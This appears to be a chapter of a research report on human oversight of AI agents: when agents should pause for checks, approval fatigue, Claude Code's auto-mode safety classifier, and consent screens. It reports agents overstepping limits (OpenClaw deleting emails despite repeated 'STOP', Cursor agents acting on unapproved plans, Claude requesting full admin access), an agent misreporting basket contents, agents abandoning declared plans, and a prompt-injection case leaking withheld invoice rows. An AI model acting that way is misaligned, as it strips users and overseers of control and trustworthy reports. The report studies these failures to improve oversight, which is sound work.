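In the paper's example, the five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and c, d and r are all 1. If steps 1 to 4 are right, the agent can only stop after step 5. The user then spends 1 on confirming and, with probability 0.15, another 2 on inspecting and repeating the step, for an average of 1.3.

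One step earlier there are two choices. Stopping after step 4 costs 2.60 and waiting until step 5 costs 2.03, so it is better to wait. That result goes into the row above it, and so on up to the start of the task (the lowest time in each row is in bold):

| Steps already confirmed | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | **5.78** | 6.12 | 6.69 | 7.17 |
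| 1 | | 4.38 | **4.36** | 4.65 | 4.82 |
| 1 and 2 | | | 3.23 | 3.08 | **2.78** |
| 1 to 3 | | | | 2.60 | **2.03** |
| 1 to 4 | | | | | **1.30** |

The agent should therefore stop after step 2 and, if the user finds no errors, continue to the end before stopping again. If step 1 turns out to be wrong, the agent should next stop after step 3, once step 1 has been corrected. This takes 5.78 units on average, compared with 7.17 if the user first checks at the end and 7.0 if the user checks every step.

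The first two steps have a 51% chance of containing a mistake, while the last three together have a 35% chance. A stop after step 2 lets the user catch most of the likely mistakes before the agent builds three more steps on them. The best places to stop depend on which steps are unreliable, so with the same five chances in reverse order, they would be after steps 3 and 5. Zhou and colleagues found the same in a simulated task of 16 steps, where the checks clustered in an unreliable stretch from step 6 to step 9.

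Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, arrive at a different rule, that the gaps between checks should never get shorter. They assume that the agent doesn't fully know what the user wants, that its guesses get worse the longer it works alone, and that a longer draft takes more effort to review. Under these assumptions, checks belong near the beginning, however reliable the steps are. That seems right for their test cases, a literature review and a website, because the user has rarely written down everything she wants. For a fixed list of groceries, the agent's error rates are probably a better guide to when to check.

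### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on three kinds of task: shopping from a list, editing an image, and playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking. They used earlier runs to estimate how often the agents got a single step right. Errors add up over a whole task, as they did in the staged summaries, even though these rates look high. An agent with an 87.5% chance of getting each step right completes eight steps without an error only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸).

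| Task | Steps | Chance that a step is right | Chance that the whole task is right | Time saved by the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 31% | 15.6% |

The agent was simulated so that its speed and mistakes were the same for everyone. Each of the 48 participants did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated stops and once with a single check at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same position. Comparing people with themselves keeps differences in speed between participants from affecting the result. Each person also did one task without an error, so that they couldn't count on finding one.

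Tasks took 228.9 seconds on average with the calculated stops, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with a check only at the end. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they only had to consider the latest steps. Diagnosis took 17% less time and repeated work 22% less.

The saving depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time |
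|---|---|
| Early | About 29% shorter |
| Middle | About 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

The agent has to repeat almost all of its work if an early error goes unnoticed until the end. A late error leaves little to repeat, but by then the user has already stopped several times to confirm steps that had no errors.

Every task in this comparison contained an error, so the 13.5% time saving applies only to runs with errors. In a run without errors, the extra stops can only add time. At the success rates in the table, about two thirds of runs would contain an error, so the schedule would probably still save time on average, though less than 13.5%.

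Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most also disagreed that the stops had disrupted their work. But they had seen an error in six of their seven tasks, so they had good reason to like checks. One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose work needs checking at intermediate stages only until it has been right several times.

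The exact position of the checks may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random on the same three tasks. The best random schedules had as many checks as the calculated one and were only slightly slower. But every step of a task was equally reliable in these simulations, so there were no especially unreliable steps for checks to target.

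### Users who look and see nothing wrong

The calculation assumes that users recognise every wrong result they look at. The planted errors were fairly easy to see, such as a game character fetching a tomato instead of an onion, but many real errors are harder to spot.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. People fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

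Users spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A schedule that minimises time would therefore look better with careless users. Once a check passes, the scheduler also treats all earlier steps as correct, so if the user misses an error and notices a problem later, she starts looking after the step that caused it.

A better display doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers that Magentic-UI had found on the web. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with it, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident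 with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6).

The same research also casts doubt on the assumption that a result is either right or wrong. Three participants would have changed some of the agent's assumptions to suit their own standards. In an earlier part of the research, people's idea of a correct answer often changed while they watched the agent work. The formula doesn't account for a confirmed step that becomes wrong later, as when a user decides halfway through that she wants a different hotel.

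It also assumes that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. In the experiment, marking a step as wrong made the agent repeat everything after it. This makes sense for an image, where each edit builds on the last, but in a basket of separate items, the agent could replace only the wrong one. The check at the end would then have required less rework, and the schedule's 17% advantage in shopping would probably have been smaller.

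The assumption is more realistic for agents that carry on after a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks rarely recovered from an error, and that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. The scheduler can use a different success probability for each step, but someone has to measure those probabilities. A designer who assumed the same probability throughout would put too few checks near the end.

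### Steps that rarely fail

These figures come from agents that are now old. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on several tests of long tasks, including OSWorld, in which models operate a computer. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of the tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

If each step of a twelve-step task is right 99.5% of the time, the whole task has a 0.995¹², or about 94%, chance of succeeding. In one of the paper's simulations of image editing, a confirmation takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and repeating a step takes ten. With a single check at the end, confirming and repairing take about 15.6 seconds on average. Adding a check halfway raises this to 23.0 seconds, because the extra check takes ten seconds and saves less than three.

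Zhou and colleagues also calculate that the best schedule has fewer checks when steps are more reliable. For a 16-step task, it has a check after nearly every step when each step is right at most 70% of the time, and only a final check at 99%.

Checks become worthwhile again as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a check halfway starts to save time at around 25 steps, and a 200-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that when steps are already very reliable, small improvements greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent, an agent with 99% reliability per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 138. As reliability improves, people give agents longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer workflows, Steel.dev lists Claude Fable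 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% under strict scoring.

These calculations count only the time spent on the task, not the loss from undetected errors. The formula therefore assigns the same checks to booking a trip and buying groceries if the agent is equally reliable at both, although participants wanted more checks for the trip.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes that loss. In his calculation, checking a draft pays only if its chance of containing an error is higher than

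time to find an error ÷ (loss from a missed error − time to repair it).

If finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, and a missed error causes ten hours of trouble, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.85%. If a missed error causes only one hour of trouble, the threshold rises to 10%. The twelve-step task has a 6% chance of an error, so it is worth checking only in the first case.

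### A step that nobody can redo

Suppose the last of the twelve steps emails an order to the café's supplier. At 99.5% per step, the schedule's only check comes after step 12, when the email has already been sent. The scheduler treats a wrong email as something the agent can redo in ten seconds, like a wrong image edit.

Under the rule for when asking is worthwhile, the owner should see the order first, because reading it takes seconds and sorting out a wrong order could take an hour.

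A designer could give the email a very high redo cost. The scheduler would then tend to put a check just before step 12, which would catch mistakes in the first eleven steps. But the scheduler's checks always inspect a step that has already run, so if the agent writes and sends the email in one step, a wrong quantity that first appears in the email still goes out. To prevent this, the designer has to split writing and sending into separate steps and require approval between them, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

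Two papers from November 2026 base the decision to ask the user on how hard an action is to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* proposes that an agent ask a person first unless it can be sure of reversing the action at an acceptable cost.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes and, by default, has the agent ask the user before taking any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. Some actions count as easy to undo only because the system keeps a backup, so the label is wrong if the backup fails. Undoing an action may also leave some of its effects in place. For example, people may remember a public message they read before the agent deleted it.

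## Permission prompts in a coding tool, and why they were replaced

Claude Code, the programming tool that JPL's engineers used to plan the Mars routes, originally required developers to confirm almost every change before it was made. The tool works on a developer's own computer, where it can edit files and run programs, so a bad command can delete work or publish private data. Until August 2026, developers by default approved most commands one at a time. A second model now does this job because Anthropic concluded that many people were no longer reading the requests.

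### Approving commands and approving plans

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair the order form on the café's website. In Manual mode, the old default, she might get these requests within a few minutes:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs the website's automatic tests |
| `npm install` | Downloads software the website depends on |
| `rm -r build` | Deletes a folder that the software can recreate |
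| `rm -r orders` | Deletes the café's record of past orders |

For each request, she can allow the command, stop the tool from asking about such commands again, or refuse. This method, called step approval, shows her exactly what will run, but the last two requests differ by a single word, and she has to know what is in each folder to judge them.

Claude Code also has plan approval. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the tool's documentation, explains that in plan mode Claude explores the project and writes a plan without editing the code. The developer then has three answers:

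- Approve the plan and let the second model check the actions that follow.
- Approve the plan and review each edit herself.
- Choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change.

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but it approves the plan while one is pending, so it needs to be used with care.

### What people approve and reject

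Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, the company reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the two approval rates, which could come from better commands or from users reading the prompts less carefully.

Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. The approval rates for the café owner's emails and the tutors' messages didn't prove it either, for the same reason.

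The standing permissions are stronger evidence, because users can't read prompts they have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. At some point, 62% of users had skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

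Carelessness explains only part of this. Earlier Anthropic research, highlighted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users let Claude run everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions beforehand with watching and stepping in, which works for a mistake that develops slowly but not for a deletion that takes a second.

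The 39% for plans is also hard to interpret. A developer who likes a plan but wants one more test will probably choose "No, keep planning", and Anthropic presumably counts that as a rejection. The figure therefore mixes refinements with caught errors, and probably includes some rejections of plans that were fine. In Gaole He and colleagues' experiment, people who could edit plans often made good ones worse.

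A user who asks for a change to a plan has at least read enough of it to want something different. She also has more reason to read a plan than a permission prompt, because a plan usually comes once per task, in ordinary words, and concerns what she wants built, which she knows better than the model does.

### How approval fatigue develops

Reading a permission prompt rarely changes a developer's decision. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and a developer gets a hundred prompts a day. On average, she will go two working weeks before she gets a prompt she should refuse, and by then she will have approved about a thousand harmless ones, each of which interrupted her work. Approval fatigue is a fairly reasonable response to those prompts, but it leaves her badly prepared to catch the dangerous command.

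Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes engineers at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, who hated "babysitting" permission prompts. Nuro couldn't let them skip the checks altogether because the security and legal risks were too great. One engineer started building a substitute that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

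### The check that replaced the prompts

He shelved the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which uses a similar idea but passes fewer decisions to a person. Before an action runs, a second model, the classifier, compares it with what the user asked for. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, hard to reverse, aimed outside the user's environment, or beyond the request. Reading files needs no check, and most edits within the project don't either, because developers can normally undo them by restoring an earlier version.

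When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role didn't match the request. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

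Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. The change therefore adds a check for someone who had switched off most prompts, although it removes one for someone who read every prompt carefully.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
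| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Last week of October | Scheduled to become the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the August change on the day it happened, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms the last row. According to the handbook, automated runs and sessions configured for US health privacy rules still start in Manual mode. In an automated run there may be nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

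### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

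This is the planted-error test that the rover, tutoring and web-agent cases lacked, and it gives a catch rate. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
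| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than with the classifier alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed, which were the ones that needed a second check. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116.

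Testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, though part of the drop may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

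Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness within the session can explain only a small part of the result. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command. Asking less often would probably help, but if it only restored the early rate, about five in six dangerous commands would still be approved.

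With some invented figures, one can estimate how much attention it takes to stop one dangerous command. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous, and that each prompt takes five seconds:

| Catch rate | Prompts per dangerous command stopped | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 17% | about 5,900 | 8 hours |
| 13.6% | about 7,400 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 20,000 | 28 hours |

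Spending even ten hours clicking through prompts is worthwhile if it stops a command that would have deleted a company's customer database, so a low catch rate doesn't by itself make the prompts worthless. They become hard to justify when an automatic check stops far more commands and takes almost none of the user's time.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product, and published the result to explain a decision it had already made, which is a reason for caution about the details it left out. For example, Anthropic did not report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a handful, the classifier's 89% could depend heavily on one or two of them.

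The setting probably made people look worse than they are. Testers lose nothing if a command deletes everything in someone else's test environment, and they may have assumed that its builders had made it safe. A developer with her own unsaved work in the folder would presumably check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. People also trusted most of the faulty plans in Gaole He and colleagues' experiment, which was independent of Anthropic.

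The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than Claude's own mistakes. The classifier compares actions with requests, so it can easily recognise a clearly dangerous command that has nothing to do with the task. Claude's mistakes are usually more plausible because Claude makes them while trying to do what the user wanted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports a test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed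 code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

We can't tell from the 52 cases whether people would have done better. Some are in the collection because an employee refused the action, so the selection favours people. The later experiment didn't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the 1,053 testers' commands. The March test did measure them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

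### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

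Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects and real losses. But auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had safer tasks or better backups.

The percentages also don't show how many sessions were flagged. Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions. Serious harm would have occurred in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and about ten of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The ranking reverses whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing the rates of serious harm across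 all sessions.

Many users in Manual mode have given standing permission to run any Python program, so some of the harmful actions in these sessions may never have produced a prompt. If so, the 6.3% partly reflects missing prompts, as well as prompts that people approved without reading.

### What outsiders found

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 720 attacks of this kind against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and in the meantime prefers to keep agents away from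 data and tools that could cause harm.

That test is also weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models.

Resilient Cyber similarly recommends combining the classifier with fixed limits, such as a list of the files and networks an agent can reach. Fixed limits give the same result every time, which a model may not do.

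*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an independent study published in November, tested Claude Code and two competing tools on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of the 52 authorized ones. On this sample, the researchers couldn't show that it distinguished between the two at all. When they resubmitted the same 24 unauthorized actions with unchanged requests, the classifier approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

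The results changed when each request included a sentence about what was permitted, for instance that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and a certain part of the project:

| Decisions by Claude Code's classifier on the same actions | Vague request | Permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, though out of scope | 67% | 8% |
| Blocked, though permitted | 42% | 2% |

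Most of the errors came from missing information. Across the three tools, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When the rule was stated from the start, Claude Code proposed no out-of-scope actions in 128 new runs.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and there were only 24 actions. Yang and colleagues also derived the added sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a real user might forget a restriction. Still, the test shows that a person can supply information the classifier lacks, such as when the developer says whether she may delete a colleague's old files. She may also miss the problem in a prompt if the command contains only a job number and the screen doesn't show whose job it is.

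Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied directly to Willison or to Yang and colleagues by early December. It had already conceded part of the criticism in March, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The published data covers only Claude Code, not the other Claude apps that were due to get auto mode in October.

### When to keep reviewing by hand

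Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Yet in its own experiment, people who reviewed actions missed 86% of the dangerous ones. A developer who follows the advice by returning to Manual mode gets the same stream of prompts that made people stop reading them.

The advice makes more sense if she asks for only a few prompts. Claude Code lets users write rules that force a prompt before certain commands, and the rules still apply in auto mode. The café's developer could require a prompt before anything changes the live website or touches the record of orders, and leave the rest to the classifier. She would then see perhaps two requests in an afternoon, both for consequential steps.

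We don't know whether she would read those two carefully. The experiment hid one dangerous command among many routine prompts, so it doesn't show how people respond when prompts are rare and usually matter. Anthropic could test this by planting the same commands in sessions where auto mode handles everything else.

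## What an approval should show, and how to make it binding

Even if the café's developer reads both of her remaining prompts carefully, she sees only the next action in each, and sometimes the harm comes from an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A second design from 2026, Guarded Commits, deals with agents that can act without approval.

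### A harmless-looking email to the auditor

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user has an agent reconcile her suppliers' invoices and tells it to give her outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The attachment contains the rows the user wanted to withhold, but this request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to someone the user had ruled out, is visible in the action itself.

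A full log of the agent's steps would contain the missing fact. The user would still have to notice that an entry about copying rows, perhaps eight steps back, concerns the file that is now attached. The ledger makes that connection for her. It follows four principles:

| Principle | What the user sees in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Repeat the user's restriction word for word | Her original request, including "summary totals only" |
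| Show the exact action | The tool, the file and the recipient, as the software recorded them |
| State the combined consequence | The agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and this email would send it to the auditor |
| Let the user check every claim | The two log entries behind that statement, which she can open, and a notice if evidence is missing |

The user has to compare the consequence with her own restriction, because the screen doesn't label the email a violation. This is much easier than making the comparison from the log. If the recipient or the file changes after her review, the software has to check again.

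### Tracing a file to its sources

The ledger's facts come from a monitor that records what the agent does, including which files it reads and writes, rather than from the agent's own description of its work. Planted text can therefore mislead the agent without changing the record.

For every file, the monitor keeps a list of sources. A new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

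sources of the new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means the new list contains at least everything in the combined list. If the agent renames report.csv or pastes it into another document, the raw rows stay on the list.

This rule is deliberately cautious. A file that contains only totals still has the raw rows as sources, since the agent had to add them up. The monitor must therefore check how the agent made the file as well as what it came from. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that an action doesn't pass just because there is no evidence against it.

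### What 80 reviewers approved

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media. Each person used one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. That gave 960 decisions:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
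| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, not from how the facts were arranged. The log and the ledger contained the same information, so the difference between them shows the effect of arrangement. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. It was probably faster, by about five seconds per decision.

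Participants stopped 45% of the unsafe requests when shown the short description and 76% when shown the ledger. Both figures are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. But half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants soon had reason to look for problems.

However, compared with the short description, the ledger doubled the time per decision, raised the workload score from 27 to 43 on a scale of 0 to 100, and led people to refuse 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. If only one request in a thousand were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, reviewers would spend about 15 extra hours and refuse about 190 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe request the ledger stopped. In practice, people who rarely saw unsafe requests would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones, but they would also miss more unsafe ones. The ledger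 therefore suits a few consequential steps better than a stream of routine ones.

The ledger seemed to help most in 12-step workflows, where a log is hardest to read. People approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests in these workflows with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, however, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram might work better. Both groups of requests are too small to support firm conclusions.

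The participants also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. When Hossain and colleagues removed the links between files and their sources, the share of cumulative violations it found fell from 86% to 60%. The share fell to 64% when part of the agent's activity went unrecorded, which seems likely in an office where people also move files by hand. If the monitor misses a violation, the user gets a clear, reassuring statement that omits it. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements.

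The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted instructions, blocking reduced forbidden actions from 52 to six for one small model and from 58 to seven for another. With the block, each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The volunteers judged different requests, but the results suggest that software should stop clear violations and leave the unknown cases, only eight of 240 in the test, to a person. That person should also see which evidence is missing.

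### Clearer displays and false confidence

A clearer display can also create false confidence. In the study of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught no more wrong answers with a new display than with the old one, but they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain, and the interval only just excludes zero. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48, apparently because people rejected fewer right answers.

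The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the task's requirements led participants to accept wrong answers. They had based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One said, "all the planning steps make sense to me". In an earlier comparison of three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. An overview shows that the agent looked in sensible places, but not whether it copied the right number.

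People also tend to believe an agent's log. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, one participant accepted the agent's report that it had added three items to a basket, although the basket contained only two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that researchers should ask what is in an agent's summary before they ask how people read it.

The ledger removes one source of false confidence, since its monitor doesn't rely on the agent's account. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log, where zero is perfect. But this difference is weak evidence that the ledger prevents false confidence, because participants never saw a false statement in the ledger.

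Showing what evidence is missing may be the most useful part of the design. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers ran tests and inspected output but often didn't check the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. A screen that listed what nobody had tested would give them a reason to be less confident on the tasks where they were more likely to miss defects.

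### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

An approval screen works only if the agent waits for the answer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces the original post by Meta's safety director and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the OpenClaw agent from her phone what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She had to run to the computer to end the program. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety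 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thinks this triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to stay within the model's text limit. Her instruction to wait wasn't in the summary. She had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

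*OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by VelvetShark, one of the tool's maintainers, explains that rules typed into the chat can disappear this way, while rules in certain files survive because the software reloads them. After the deletion, OpenClaw saved a new rule to such a file, requiring it to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it works only if the model follows it. VelvetShark writes that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends permission checks and limits on tools for real safety.

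Yue's instruction worked as a confirmation point only as long as the model followed it, because the agent could delete emails the whole time. Her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't reveal this weakness.

### Plans that Cursor ran before anyone accepted them

Plan Mode in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is supposed to write a plan and wait for approval. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a report on Cursor's forum about a version from November 2025, a user describes walking away while the agent was still writing a plan and returning to find that it had started to carry it out. When the user objected, the agent quoted an instruction to "Implement the plan as specified", which the user had never written.

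Cursor's staff replied that this was a confirmed bug and that Plan Mode should wait for explicit approval. The user then reproduced it in another project, where the editor switched from planning to acting and began writing code after being asked to save the plan as a file. The agent's replies still described the instruction as a message from the user. If so, some part of the software probably inserted it, and the model had no way to tell it from a real user message.

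A later report, *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, describes a failure with a simpler cause. The user wrote "Do it", meaning that the agent should change the plan, but the model took this as permission to start implementing it. Cursor's staff called such unwanted switches a known class of bugs. A button labelled "Build" avoids this ambiguity, but only if the agent can't edit files until someone presses it.

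### How often agents follow the plans they write

An agent may also wait for approval of its plan and then do something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out. In the usual set-up, the plan is just text in the prompt, and the model chooses one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent had completed every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

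| Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan, lowest and highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation | 22% to 27% |
| Web tasks, first test (Mind2Web) | 28% to 45% |
| Software repairs | 12% to 25% |
| Web tasks, second test (WebArena) | 42% to 68% |

On the household tasks, the models kept to longer plans less often. They followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and none of those with more than ten.

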